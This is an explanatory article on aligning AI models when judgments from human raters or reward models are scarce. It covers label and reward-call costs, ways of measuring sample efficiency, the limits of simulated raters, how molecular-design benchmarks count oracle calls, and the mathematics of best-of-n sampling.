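# Query-limited alignment: designing and comparing alignment methods when calls to a reward model or human rater are capped

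## What is a query in alignment, and why is it scarce?

Query-limited alignment is the study of how to align an AI model when the developer can obtain only a limited number of judgments of its outputs. Aligning a model here means adjusting it after its main training so that its outputs come closer to what people want. No one can write down a formula for what people want from an essay or a picture, so most methods adjust the model using judgments of its outputs. These judgments come from a person or from a second model that predicts people's choices, and each request for one is called a query.

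The process starts from a base model, meaning the language or image model as it stands before the alignment method changes it. A language model fresh from its main training simply continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the largest base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and some calendar trivia, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model of the same size, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. The fact is present in both outputs. What differs is the manner, and manner is most of what judges' verdicts teach. (In practice the "base model" in an alignment experiment has often had some training in following instructions already.)

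### From a choice to a score

The usual query is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers ask for choices because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response may still be wrong. Some interfaces collect finer grades. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but its researchers reduced the grades to a win or loss for training. So a query that takes a rater minutes to read may yield a single bit of information.

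To learn from such choices, a method needs a link between hidden quality and visible preference. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, write it for a prompt *x* and responses *y* and *y′* as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

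Here *r* is the reward, a number for how good a response is, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

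The formula also shows why some labels provide little information. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the probability as the preference of a whole population of raters and each label as one random draw from it. Raters may therefore disagree about a close pair even when they are all paying attention. If two responses differ by 0.2 in reward, 55% of people prefer the first, and it takes about 400 labels for that five-point margin above 50% to reach two standard errors. If the responses differ by 2, fewer than ten labels are enough.

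A reward model is a model that learns *r* from these choices. For each labelled pair, with *y⁺* the winner and *y⁻* the loser, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

where φ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. If the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, this loss is 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. The finished reward model can score any response to any prompt with no rater present.

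### Two ways of using the labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human comparisons of its responses and fits a reward model to them. In the third step, the policy (the model being aligned) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, because the reward model was trained on few responses unlike the starting model's and its scores for them are unreliable.

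Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It takes β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, where π is the policy's probability for a response and π_ref is the starting model's. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that the developer can minimise directly on the labelled pairs. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against the starting model. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Later variants ask the judge for new comparisons as the policy changes, and Liu and colleagues report that this improves results.

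### Labels, reward calls and responses

These methods use three separate resources. A human label is one judgment by a person, usually a choice between two responses. A reward call is one evaluation by a reward model or an AI judge. A generated response is one output from the policy or the base model, whether or not it is judged. Papers use the word "sample" for more than one of these. Liu and colleagues call a method sample-efficient when it needs few preference queries, while a typical run in *Flow-Direct* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,600 samples that are generated images, each requiring one reward call.

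An example with invented but typical numbers shows how the three differ. A developer buys 20,000 human comparisons, trains a reward model on them, then runs 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 responses per step. A second developer uses the same reward model for best-of-n sampling with n = 16. For each user request, the base model writes 16 responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

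| Stage | Human labels | Reward calls | Generated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF: collecting comparisons | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| RLHF: fitting the reward model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF: reinforcement learning | 0 | 512,000 | 512,000 |
| RLHF: answering one request afterwards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-16: answering one request | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| DPO on the same comparisons | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

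(The reward model does score pairs while it is learning, but this is ordinary training computation on labels that the developer has already bought.)

RLHF uses human labels once to train the reward model, then makes hundreds of thousands of reward calls during policy training, and needs neither afterward. Best-of-16 needs no policy training but makes 16 reward calls per request, so after 32,000 requests it has used as many as the whole RLHF run. The zero in its human-label column slightly understates its use of labels, because the reward model was trained on them. A comparison of the two methods "at the same budget" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which column the budget refers to.

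The number of reward calls can differ from the number of responses, although the two rise together in the table. An AI judge that compares two responses handles both in one call. A method that scores unfinished responses may make several calls to produce one output. Tan and colleagues steer 1,600 new images using a set of already scored images, with no further reward calls.

### Raters' pay, skill and time

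Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Wages account for a good part of that. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, crowdworkers earned £9 an hour and a label cost $0.083, or about 25 seconds of work. At that wage, a dollar buys about five minutes, a plausible time for reading two long responses and choosing between them. It buys far less of a mathematician's or programmer's time.

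The price per label also leaves out the labels that the buyer discards. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had crowdworkers annotate uses of the word "they", at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay all 41 workers but discarded the answers of 23, mostly for inattention, which raised the price per 100 usable examples to $93.33. That was more than the $68.75 per 100 for local students, who had initially seemed more expensive. Lambert expects similar waste in preference labelling, with a larger share of the early batches discarded.

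More money does not always buy more labels. Vendors have a limited supply of qualified people and, by Lambert's account, serve big or prestigious customers first. Buyers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. A smaller contract costs roughly $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, for a total of 50,000 to 500,000 labels at $1 to $10 each. Buyers also can't easily stockpile labels, because old labels seem to become less useful as the model changes. Labels seem to be most useful when they concern the outputs of the current model or a close relative. Lambert concedes that the evidence for this is poorly documented, though the repeated rounds of collection behind Llama 2 and the early Claude models are consistent with it.

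The largest developers' total spending on this is uncertain. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, a data vendor, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Those revenues cover every kind of annotation, including worked solutions by experts, so they support the paper's claim about human data in general better than any claim about preference labels.

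### The price of a reward call

AI judges are much cheaper, but their prices vary widely. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which compares spending on example answers with spending on preference pairs, estimates the cost of both human and machine annotation. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) prices preference pairs for which one open model writes the conversations and another picks the winner. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) prices opinion labelling in text by crowdworkers, a language model on the researchers' own hardware, and a top commercial model. Tan and colleagues report the fee for having Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rate, from 0 to 10, how well an image matches its prompt.

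| What the judge does | Human price | AI price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two responses | about $1 or more; can exceed $10 per prompt | under $0.01 | Lambert |
| Annotates one training example | $0.50 to $1.00 (a 2021 estimate) | $0.001 to $0.01 | *Balancing the Budget* |
| Labels a helpfulness pair | | $0.0102, writing included | *Human or Synthetic?* |
| Labels a summarization pair | | $0.0194, writing included | *Human or Synthetic?* |
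| Labels a comment for hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Labels opinions in a text | £0.41 per "three way annotated" example | up to $0.0025 (own hardware); about $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Rates an image against its prompt | | $0.002611 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | Tan and colleagues |

One human comparison, at a dollar a label, costs as much as 383 of the Gemini ratings. Tan and colleagues describe their Gemini reward as "genuinely expensive", yet their largest budget for it, 800 calls, came to $2.09. That fee is hardly an obstacle for a single run, but it becomes one when a run needs many more calls. The 512,000 reward calls in the hypothetical RLHF run would cost about $1,340 at the Gemini price and about $184,000 at the GPT-5.2 Pro price. Human raters at a dollar each would cost $512,000,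 which is one good reason to put a reward model between the raters and the policy.

The $0.36 estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro is well above the rule of thumb that AI feedback costs less than a cent. Lambert's example of a judge at the lower price is GPT-4o, now an old model, while the GPT-5.2 Pro estimate assumes a premium rate and about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by) per example. Using the strongest available model to judge long outputs can therefore cost nearly as much as a crowdworker, while using the ordinary GPT-5.2 to judge short comments at a bulk discount costs a tenth of a cent. A query budget should be based on the price of the specific judge that will be used.

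Human and AI labels also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. More labels average out noise, but more calls to the same biased judge do not remove its bias.

For many tasks, the time a query takes matters more than its fee. To judge a program, a developer may have to run its whole test suite, and to judge an agent, a model that acts through software over many steps, the developer may have to wait for it to finish the job. Tan and colleagues also have in mind laboratory experiments and physical simulations, such as tests of how tightly a molecule binds in protein design or how much drag a shape produces in car design. The total time depends on how many judgments can run in parallel. If each takes ten minutes, 800 in sequence take five and a half days. In 50 rounds of 16, as Tan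 and colleagues arrange them for the Gemini task, they take a little over eight hours, provided that there is equipment to run 16 at once. Best-of-n sampling has a milder version of the problem, since the user waits for the scores as well as the text.

### When something else runs out first

Generating responses sometimes takes more time and money than judging them. A language model generates a response one token at a time, with a pass through the network for each, while a reward model processes the finished response in a single pass. If the two models are the same size, they do a similar amount of arithmetic, but the reward model finishes far sooner because it processes the tokens in parallel. When the reward model is small and runs on the developer's own hardware, with no fee per call, generation takes most of the time and money. Best-of-16 is then expensive because it generates 16 responses,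 and a method that halves the reward calls by generating twice as much text increases the total time and expense.

In the *Flow-Direct* experiments, for example, one reward is the size of the image file after JPEG compression. A computer can measure this instantly, while generating each image takes 50 steps through a large generative model. Tan and colleagues still cap this reward at 1,600 calls, treating it as a stand-in for one that takes far more resources to evaluate. That is a reasonable way to test a method, but it does not make the method efficient for optimizing file size. They acknowledge that their procedure runs the generator more than most rival methods do, and they intend it for cases where evaluating the reward is the bottleneck.

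Training on the judgments is usually cheap. *Balancing the Budget* puts the computing cost of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model at about $0.00001 per example. That looks like a mistake, since the paper's figures of $1.75 per hour of GPU rental and 10,000 examples per hour give $0.000175. The corrected cost is less than a fifth of the lowest annotation price in the paper, so the conclusion that annotation costs more than fine-tuning still holds.

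### Users and paid raters

The raters discussed so far charge for their labels, but users provide some labels for free. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, Midjourney offers several images and records which one the user picks, and many products have a thumbs-up button. Liu and colleagues argue that learning from users and learning from paid annotators are different problems, and they match each to a setting in bandit theory, the branch of statistics that studies learning by trial among uncertain options.

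A product that learns from its users has to care about every response it shows. The measure of failure is regret, which for one comparison is

$$R_t = r(x,y^\star) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) + r(x,y')\big)$$

where *y\** is the best possible response to the prompt, and *y* and *y′* are the two that the user saw. If the best response is worth 5 and the user sees responses worth 5 and 1, the regret is 2, even though one of the pair was perfect. The aim is to keep the sum of these losses small over the product's whole life. Such a product must *explore*, by trying responses whose quality is uncertain, and also *exploit*, by serving what already works. The safe course is to show two good answers, and good answers tend to lie close together in reward, where each label is at its noisiest. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, and the two texts are nearly the same.

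A developer using paid annotators can ignore regret while collecting labels, because nobody relies on the responses the annotators read. Those responses can be odd or plainly bad if comparing them is informative. Only the final model's quality and the number of labels used matter. Bandit theorists call this setting best arm identification. A method that saves labels by showing people strange responses could suit paid annotation but be unusable in a live product, even with the same number of queries.

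## How is sample efficiency measured, and what do the counts leave out?

Sample efficiency is the alignment quality a method reaches with a given number of queries. Researchers measure it by testing the model at intervals during training and plotting quality against queries used. Quality usually means win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference model's. A claim that one method is "ten times more efficient" than another reduces two such curves to one number, which depends on how the researchers compare the curves and which queries they count.

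The win rate also depends on how a study combines the rater's preferences across prompts. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) train a 9-billion-parameter language model on choices from a simulated rater and average that rater's preference probabilities over the test prompts. If the rater prefers the new model's response with probability 55% on every prompt, the win rate is 55%. A study that counts a prompt as won whenever the probability exceeds 50% would report a win rate of 100% for the same model.

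### Four ways to read the curve

The simplest measure of sample efficiency is quality at a fixed budget. Every method gets, say, 20,000 human labels, and the researchers compare win rates at the end. This suits a developer who has already signed a contract for that many labels. It doesn't show whether a method's win rate levelled off at 5,000 labels or was still rising at 20,000.

A developer who needs a certain quality would rather know how many queries it takes to reach it. Liu and colleagues plot this for several win rates, comparing methods that choose informative responses with one that doesn't. Reporting several targets is better than reporting one, because the ratio between two methods' query counts usually changes with the target. A run that never reaches the target has no query count, and leaving it out of a method's average makes the method look better than it is.

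The area under the curve (AUC) covers the whole run. If *s_t* is the quality after *t* queries and *B* is the budget, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} s_t$$

which is just the average height of the curve. Early progress raises it, so a method can win on AUC and still finish with the worse model. It also depends heavily on *B*. *SEISMO* (2026), which has a language model propose new molecules and learn from their scores, uses 50 scoring calls in its main runs. For comparison with older work at 1,000 and 10,000 calls, it holds the score fixed at the best of those first 50. Over 10,000 calls, the AUC of such a flat line is nearly the same as its final height, and the speed of the first 50 calls almost disappears from the number.

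*SEISMO*'s curve tracks the best score found so far, so it never falls. But a policy's win rate can fall, and Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods for updating a policy during label collection often collapse after a while. Plotting a best-so-far curve for a policy requires testing every version and keeping the best one, and those tests use queries too.

Cumulative regret is the measure for products that learn from live users. Liu and colleagues also give a version of the regret for one comparison that needs only preferences:

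$$R_t = P(y^\star \succ y) + P(y^\star \succ y') - 1$$

If the best response would beat the two responses on screen 70% and 60% of the time, the regret is 0.3. If both are as good as the best, each probability is one half and the regret is zero. A low total doesn't imply a good final model, because a product that keeps showing the same two decent answers accumulates regret slowly and learns nothing. Outside a simulation, nobody can compute regret exactly because the best response is unknown. Liu and colleagues also criticise an earlier study by Dwaracherla and colleagues for using a selection rule designed to limit regret but judging it by the model's average quality, which is the measure for paid annotation.

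### Crossing curves and the logarithmic axis

Asghari and colleagues fit their win rates with the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where *n* is the number of labels, *a* is the number at which the formula gives 50%, and *b* sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. The same formula can describe two invented methods. Method A starts early and improves slowly (*a* = 100, *b* = 0.1), while method B starts late and improves faster (*a* = 1,000, *b* = 0.2).

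| Human labels | Win rate, method A | Win rate, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.3% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 20,000 | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| 100,000 | 74.9% | 80.1% |

A needs about 930 labels to reach a 60% win rate and B needs about 3,050, but to reach 80%, A needs about 954,000 and B about 98,000. One paper could correctly report that A is about three times as efficient, and another that B is about ten times as efficient. At a budget of 20,000 labels, B produces the better model, but A has the higher AUC, 67.3% against 66.3% (counting each method's win rate as 50% until its curve starts to rise).

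On a linear axis that runs to 100,000 labels, A's entire lead falls within the first tenth of the width, where a reader could easily miss it. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width, which makes it easy to see where the curves cross. It also makes ratios visible, because the curve of a method that needs a tenth as many labels as another is always the same distance to the left. Asghari and colleagues argue for a logarithmic axis for these reasons.

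The drawback of the logarithmic axis is that it makes distant extrapolations look close. The projected thousandfold gain compares one million labels for the best method with one billion for the standard one. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts with one choice collected for each, so one billion labels is 5,000 times the number collected, but that gap spans less than four gridlines on the axis.

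Crossings also occur in real results, with a clear example in molecular design. There, a program proposes molecules and a scoring function, called an oracle, rates each one, much as a reward model rates responses. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency Matters*, tested 25 methods with at most 10,000 oracle calls per task. *FORGE* (2026), which introduces a newer method, gives results for some of the same methods at 1,000 calls.

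| Method | Total score at 10,000 calls (23 tasks) | Total score at 1,000 calls (22 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| REINVENT (reinforcement learning) | 14.196 | 10.68 |
| Graph GA (mutates and recombines molecules) | 13.751 | 10.90 |
| GP BO (fits a statistical model to past scores to choose the next tests) | 13.156 | 11.27 |

The order reverses completely. The two columns cover different numbers of tasks, so their totals aren't comparable, but the missing task doesn't explain the reversal, because removing any single task from the results of Gao and colleagues leaves the order of the methods unchanged. A likely reason is that GP BO learns a lot from each score, while REINVENT has to retrain a neural network and needs thousands of scores before the retraining helps much. The gaps at 1,000 calls are small and the totals have no error bars, so the exact order there is less certain than the fact that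 it changes.

### What the label axis omits

Asghari and colleagues report that their method matches standard RLHF with 200,000 rater choices while using fewer than 20,000. The horizontal axis of their plot counts only those choices. Their published protocol gives enough detail to work out some of what that count omits. The totals below are calculated from that protocol and are not figures from the paper.

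Their method collects choices in batches of 64. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses, and the rater compares two of them. The learned reward model then scores all 16, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses help to train the policy. The policy then writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. The reward model scores these too, but the rater never sees them. Each batch of 64 choices therefore involves 2 × 64 × 16 = 2,048 generated and scored responses, or 32 per choice, which comes to 640,000 responses for 20,000 choices.

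This is a minimum, because the version that selects informative pairs also passes the first 1,024 responses through 200 small extra networks, which work in 100 pairs, before querying the rater. These networks reuse the large network's output, so they add little computation. The main expense is in writing and scoring the responses. A developer paying a dollar for each human label would probably accept that expense gladly, but one whose reward calls are expensive would not, and a graph of win rate against labels does not show the expense.

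The standard method also makes queries that its count of choices leaves out. Asghari and colleagues call this method offline RLHF because it collects all its choices on the base model's responses before training the policy. With 200,000 choices, training runs for 3,125 batches. The researchers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 160 batches and keep the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Testing about 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts each takes roughly 20,000 simulator judgments, as many as the rival method's entire label budget.

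Counting the queries used to choose a checkpoint would raise offline RLHF's query count by only about 10%. This correction favours the new method, so the headline claim still holds. Choosing a checkpoint would work less well with human raters, because a person returns a single choice, whereas the simulator returns a probability such as 0.62. A win rate from 1,000 human choices has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-looking one would appear about three points better than it was. Asghari and colleagues avoid reporting this inflated figure by measuring the final win rates on a separate set of 1,000 prompts.

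Tuning could be a larger omission. The team developed all the methods by trial and error and used the same 1,000 test prompts to choose hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust. Each setting they tried needed a training run, with its own choices from the rater, and then at least 1,000 judgments to test the result. Ten trial runs of 20,000 choices each would use 200,000 labels, enough to cancel the saving in labels. With a simulated rater, these trials use only computing time. A developer with real raters has to pay for the labels or tune on a simulator and hope that the settings also work with real raters.

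### How many comparisons a small difference takes

Suppose people prefer model A's responses to model B's 55% of the time. About 400 comparisons are too few to show reliably that the true figure isn't 50%. With that many, a five-point margin equals two standard errors, but the observed margin varies from one experiment to the next, so about half of all experiments of that size would fall short of the threshold even though A is better.

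The usual standard asks for more. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and it requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The first condition contributes the 1.96 in the formula below and the second the 0.84:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

The number of comparisons needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of its margin over 50%. A 60% preference takes about 190 comparisons, a 52% preference about 4,900, and a 51% preference about 19,600. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026) derives a rule for how often to repeat a noisy measurement. For a five-point margin at 5% risk, the rule gives about 740 repetitions, close to the standard calculation.

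Comparing two models indirectly takes even more labels. Suppose each is tested against a common reference, and their win rates are 60% and 65%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second would be preferred in about 55% of direct comparisons with the first. With separate samples, showing that the two win rates differ takes about 1,470 comparisons per model, or 2,940 in total. When human labels are scarce, it is better to compare the two models directly.

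Noise can also make a bad method appear to need few calls. Fackeldey and Schütte show this in a toy problem where a program searches for a 30-bit string with at least 28 ones, using a judge that returns the number of ones with random error. At a moderate noise level, a search that treats every score as exact stops after 105 calls on average, but its answer meets the target in only 4% of runs. Scoring every candidate eight times raises this to 100% and takes 1,210 calls. Rescoring only the candidates that seem close to the target takes 371 calls and succeeds in 96% of runs. Counting calls until the search reports success would rank the first search best, even though its answers are usually wrong.

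Training results also vary from run to run, and extra test comparisons can't reduce that variation. On one task in Gao and colleagues' experiments, REINVENT averages 0.178 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.358. Those numbers are consistent with one run scoring about 0.89 and four scoring zero, in which case a paper that ran each method once could have reported either score.

### What simulated raters cannot test

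At a dollar a label, one run of offline RLHF with 200,000 choices would cost $200,000, and a proper comparison needs several methods and runs and a lot of tuning. Most researchers therefore replace people with a simulated rater, which is a strong reward model or AI judge. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model built from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probability of preferring one to the other, and the choice is drawn at random with that probability. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro is far larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, they argue, the choices are too complex for the policy to imitate easily, as human choices may also be.

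Besides being cheaper, simulation is a sensible way to rank methods under controlled conditions. The same judge evaluates every method, other researchers can repeat the experiment, and the judge can compare thousands of test responses overnight.

But the random draws imitate only one kind of disagreement. They treat each label as an independent flip of a weighted coin, with the same weight for every rater. If half the raters strongly preferred short answers and the other half long ones, the simulator would represent this as a tie and assign labels by fair coin flips. In a real project, one batch might come mostly from the first group and the next from the second. The 64 labels within a batch would then lean the same way instead of averaging out, and a method that updates its policy after every batch would shift toward short answers and then toward long ones.

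Simulated raters also don't drift. They are as likely to prefer a given response in a pair at the end of the experiment as at the start, whereas people reinterpret the guidelines and come to expect more as responses improve. This could matter more for a method that collects labels over many rounds than for one that collects them all at once. Simulated raters don't tire either. Methods often save labels by choosing pairs that are hard to predict, which may take people longer to read and lead to more careless answers late in a shift. If each chosen comparison took a person twice as long, a method that halved the number of labels would save no wages.

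Researchers could build some of this into their simulators, for instance by giving simulated raters different preferences. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving using a single reward model, so their result covers only one consistent judge. The same reward model is also used to calculate the final win rates, which therefore measure agreement with the simulator rather than whether people would prefer the resulting model.

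### Total queries and rounds of querying

A method can ask for one judgment at a time and learn from each answer before the next request, or it can send a large batch and wait. Fackeldey and Schütte analyse the trade-off for searches that keep the best candidates found so far. If each new candidate has probability *q* of improving on the current best, and the judge scores *M* candidates per round, the expected number of calls before an improvement is

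$$E(M) = \frac{M}{1-(1-q)^M}$$

With *q* = 0.1, single requests take 10 calls and 10 rounds on average, while batches of ten take about 15 calls but only 1.5 rounds. In the extra calls, the judge scores candidates that come after the first success in a batch. Fackeldey and Schütte prove that *E(M)* never falls as the batch grows, so requesting candidates one at a time always uses the fewest calls on average.

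They also measured the effect in a search for a string of 40 ones. The last column below shows the total waiting time if every round takes ten minutes, whatever its size.

| Candidates per round | Calls | Rounds | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 236 | 39 hours |
| 2 | 241 | 118 | 20 hours |
| 5 | 248 | 48 | 8 hours |
| 20 | 298 | 15 | 2.5 hours |
| 32 | 338 | 11 | 1.8 hours |

Batches of two halve the waiting time but need one extra call, and batches of five cut it by four fifths but need eight extra calls. The problem is artificial, so the exact numbers won't carry over to alignment, but a moderate batch size may often be better than a very small or very large one.

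When humans provide the labels, the number of rounds can determine whether a method is usable. The method of Asghari and colleagues collects 20,000 choices in about 313 rounds and updates the model after each. Offline RLHF collects its 200,000 choices in one round. A label vendor that delivers weekly, as in the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, would need about six years for 313 rounds. The method therefore needs raters who are on call and a system that sends them fresh responses within minutes. Asghari and colleagues also test a compromise that retrains after every 25,600 choices. It would take about eight rounds to collect 200,000 labels, which would fit a vendor's schedule much better.

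### How molecular design counts its calls

Researchers in molecular design faced these problems earlier, because their most useful oracles are laboratory experiments and slow simulations. Gao and colleagues complained in 2022 that many researchers didn't report how many molecules they had scored, although the numbers differed by orders of magnitude. One popular test scores how drug-like a molecule looks. Given enough calls, even random sampling could reach what is probably the maximum score, so comparing methods without a cap revealed almost nothing about them.

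Gao and colleagues' PMO benchmark allows 10,000 oracle calls per task and ranks methods by the area under the curve (AUC) of the ten best molecules' average score against the number of calls. All methods that need a database use the same one, and each method gets its own tuning and several independent runs. Under these rules, most of the supposedly state-of-the-art methods failed to beat their predecessors. Gao and colleagues consider even 10,000 calls generous because real experiments would allow only hundreds, and no method they tested could reliably solve the tasks within hundreds of calls.

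A capped query count can leave out calls made before the counted run. Blaschke, Kienzle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Drug Discovery*, point out that two leading methods, f-RAG and GenMol, use settings and vocabularies of molecular fragments adapted to the specific PMO tasks. Any scoring calls used in that preparation fall outside the 10,000-call cap. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a newer benchmark based on simulated binding to proteins, addresses the tuning of settings by splitting its 25 tasks into validation and test tasks. Developers choose their settings on the validation tasks and freeze them before running the test tasks under a strict call budget. Settings often transferred poorly from one task to another, so tuning on the test tasks would have given an advantage.

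Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of their calls in *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization*. Their method trains a policy in 25 steps, each with 300 calls for training and 100 for evaluation. The run therefore uses 7,500 calls for training and 2,500 for evaluation, which together reach the cap of 10,000. They report compute separately, at about 200 GPU-hours per task. Two rival methods with the same call budget use roughly 690 and 82 GPU-hours per task when their one-time training is spread over 14 tasks, so Li and colleagues claim no compute advantage.

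The 10,000 calls still leave out the scoring used to pick the starting molecules, 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. Because the selection depended partly on score, at least those 1,100 molecules must have been scored for each task. All the methods share the 100 test molecules, but only the new method trains on the other 1,000.

Sample counts also depend on what qualifies as a call. In *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, bin Javaid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) count each distinct molecule once, since a program can store its score and look it up again. They exclude calls on validation molecules because they used those only to log progress, not to decide when to stop. Both choices are reasonable for a scoring function that always returns the same number. But a second human label on the same pair adds information, so it should count as another query.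 Bin Javaid and colleagues also object that PMO's cap treats each task in isolation and ignores the total resources a method uses over many inputs. That total matters just as much when an aligned model answers millions of requests.

Recent papers combine several measures. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with 33 other methods at 210 calls. It reports the AUC, the final quality, and how many times larger each rival's budget would have to be to match Opus 5's final score. However, a method can reach another limit before it runs out of calls. An extended *SEISMO* run ended after 133 rounds because the conversation had filled its language model's 200,000-token context window.

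### What a fair comparison should report

- Quality at several budgets on a logarithmic axis, and the queries needed for several targets, including which methods never reached them.
- Separate totals for human labels, reward calls and generated responses, both during training and for each request afterwards.
- The judgments that went into choosing settings and checkpoints, with a separate set of prompts for the final test.
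- The number of rounds, the batch size and the time each judgment takes.
- Who or what the judge was, how any simulated rater produced its choices, and whether the same judge supplied both the training labels and the final win rates.
- The spread over repeated runs, and enough test comparisons to detect the difference that the paper claims.

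## What does best-of-n sampling gain from each extra reward call?

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of *n* independent responses from the base model, is the simplest way to use reward calls to improve responses. It involves no training, so a developer can change *n* from one request to the next or switch to a new reward model at any time. But it needs reward calls for as long as the product runs, unless the developer trains a model to imitate the winning responses. A short calculation gives the exact gain from each extra call, at least when no two responses get the same score.

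### Win rate, KL divergence and reward

Imagine ranking everything the base model might write for one prompt from the lowest score to the highest. Let *u* be a response's quantile in this ranking, so that a response at *u* = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the base model would write. A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* responses lands below *u* only if all *n* of them do, which happens with probability *uⁿ*. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

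$$f_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

The win rate over the base model is the average of *u* under this density:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n\,u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains the result without calculus. If we draw *n* + 1 responses from the base model, give *n* of them to best-of-n and keep one as the base model's own answer, each response is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-n therefore has the best one *n* times out of *n* + 1.

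The density also gives the KL divergence, because *f_n(u)* is the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response at quantile *u*. With *n* = 16, the very best response becomes 16 times as likely as under the base model, and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of ln *u* under the density is −1/*n*, so

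$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Neither result depends on the prompt, the base model or the reward, but the gain in reward depends on how widely the scores spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the average gain, measured in standard deviations, is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. It grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), though this formula overestimates the gain at practical values of *n* (2.88 at *n* = 64, where the true value is 2.34).

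| *n* | Win rate over the base model | KL divergence | Gain in reward (standard deviations) | Gain per extra call since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.061 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.012 |

Each quadrupling of the reward calls adds a smaller gain than the one before. After *n* responses, the next has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of beating the best so far, so the seventeenth response improves the result only 1 time in 17. Under the normal model, a gain of one standard deviation takes 4 calls, two take about 27, three about 440 and four about 18,000.

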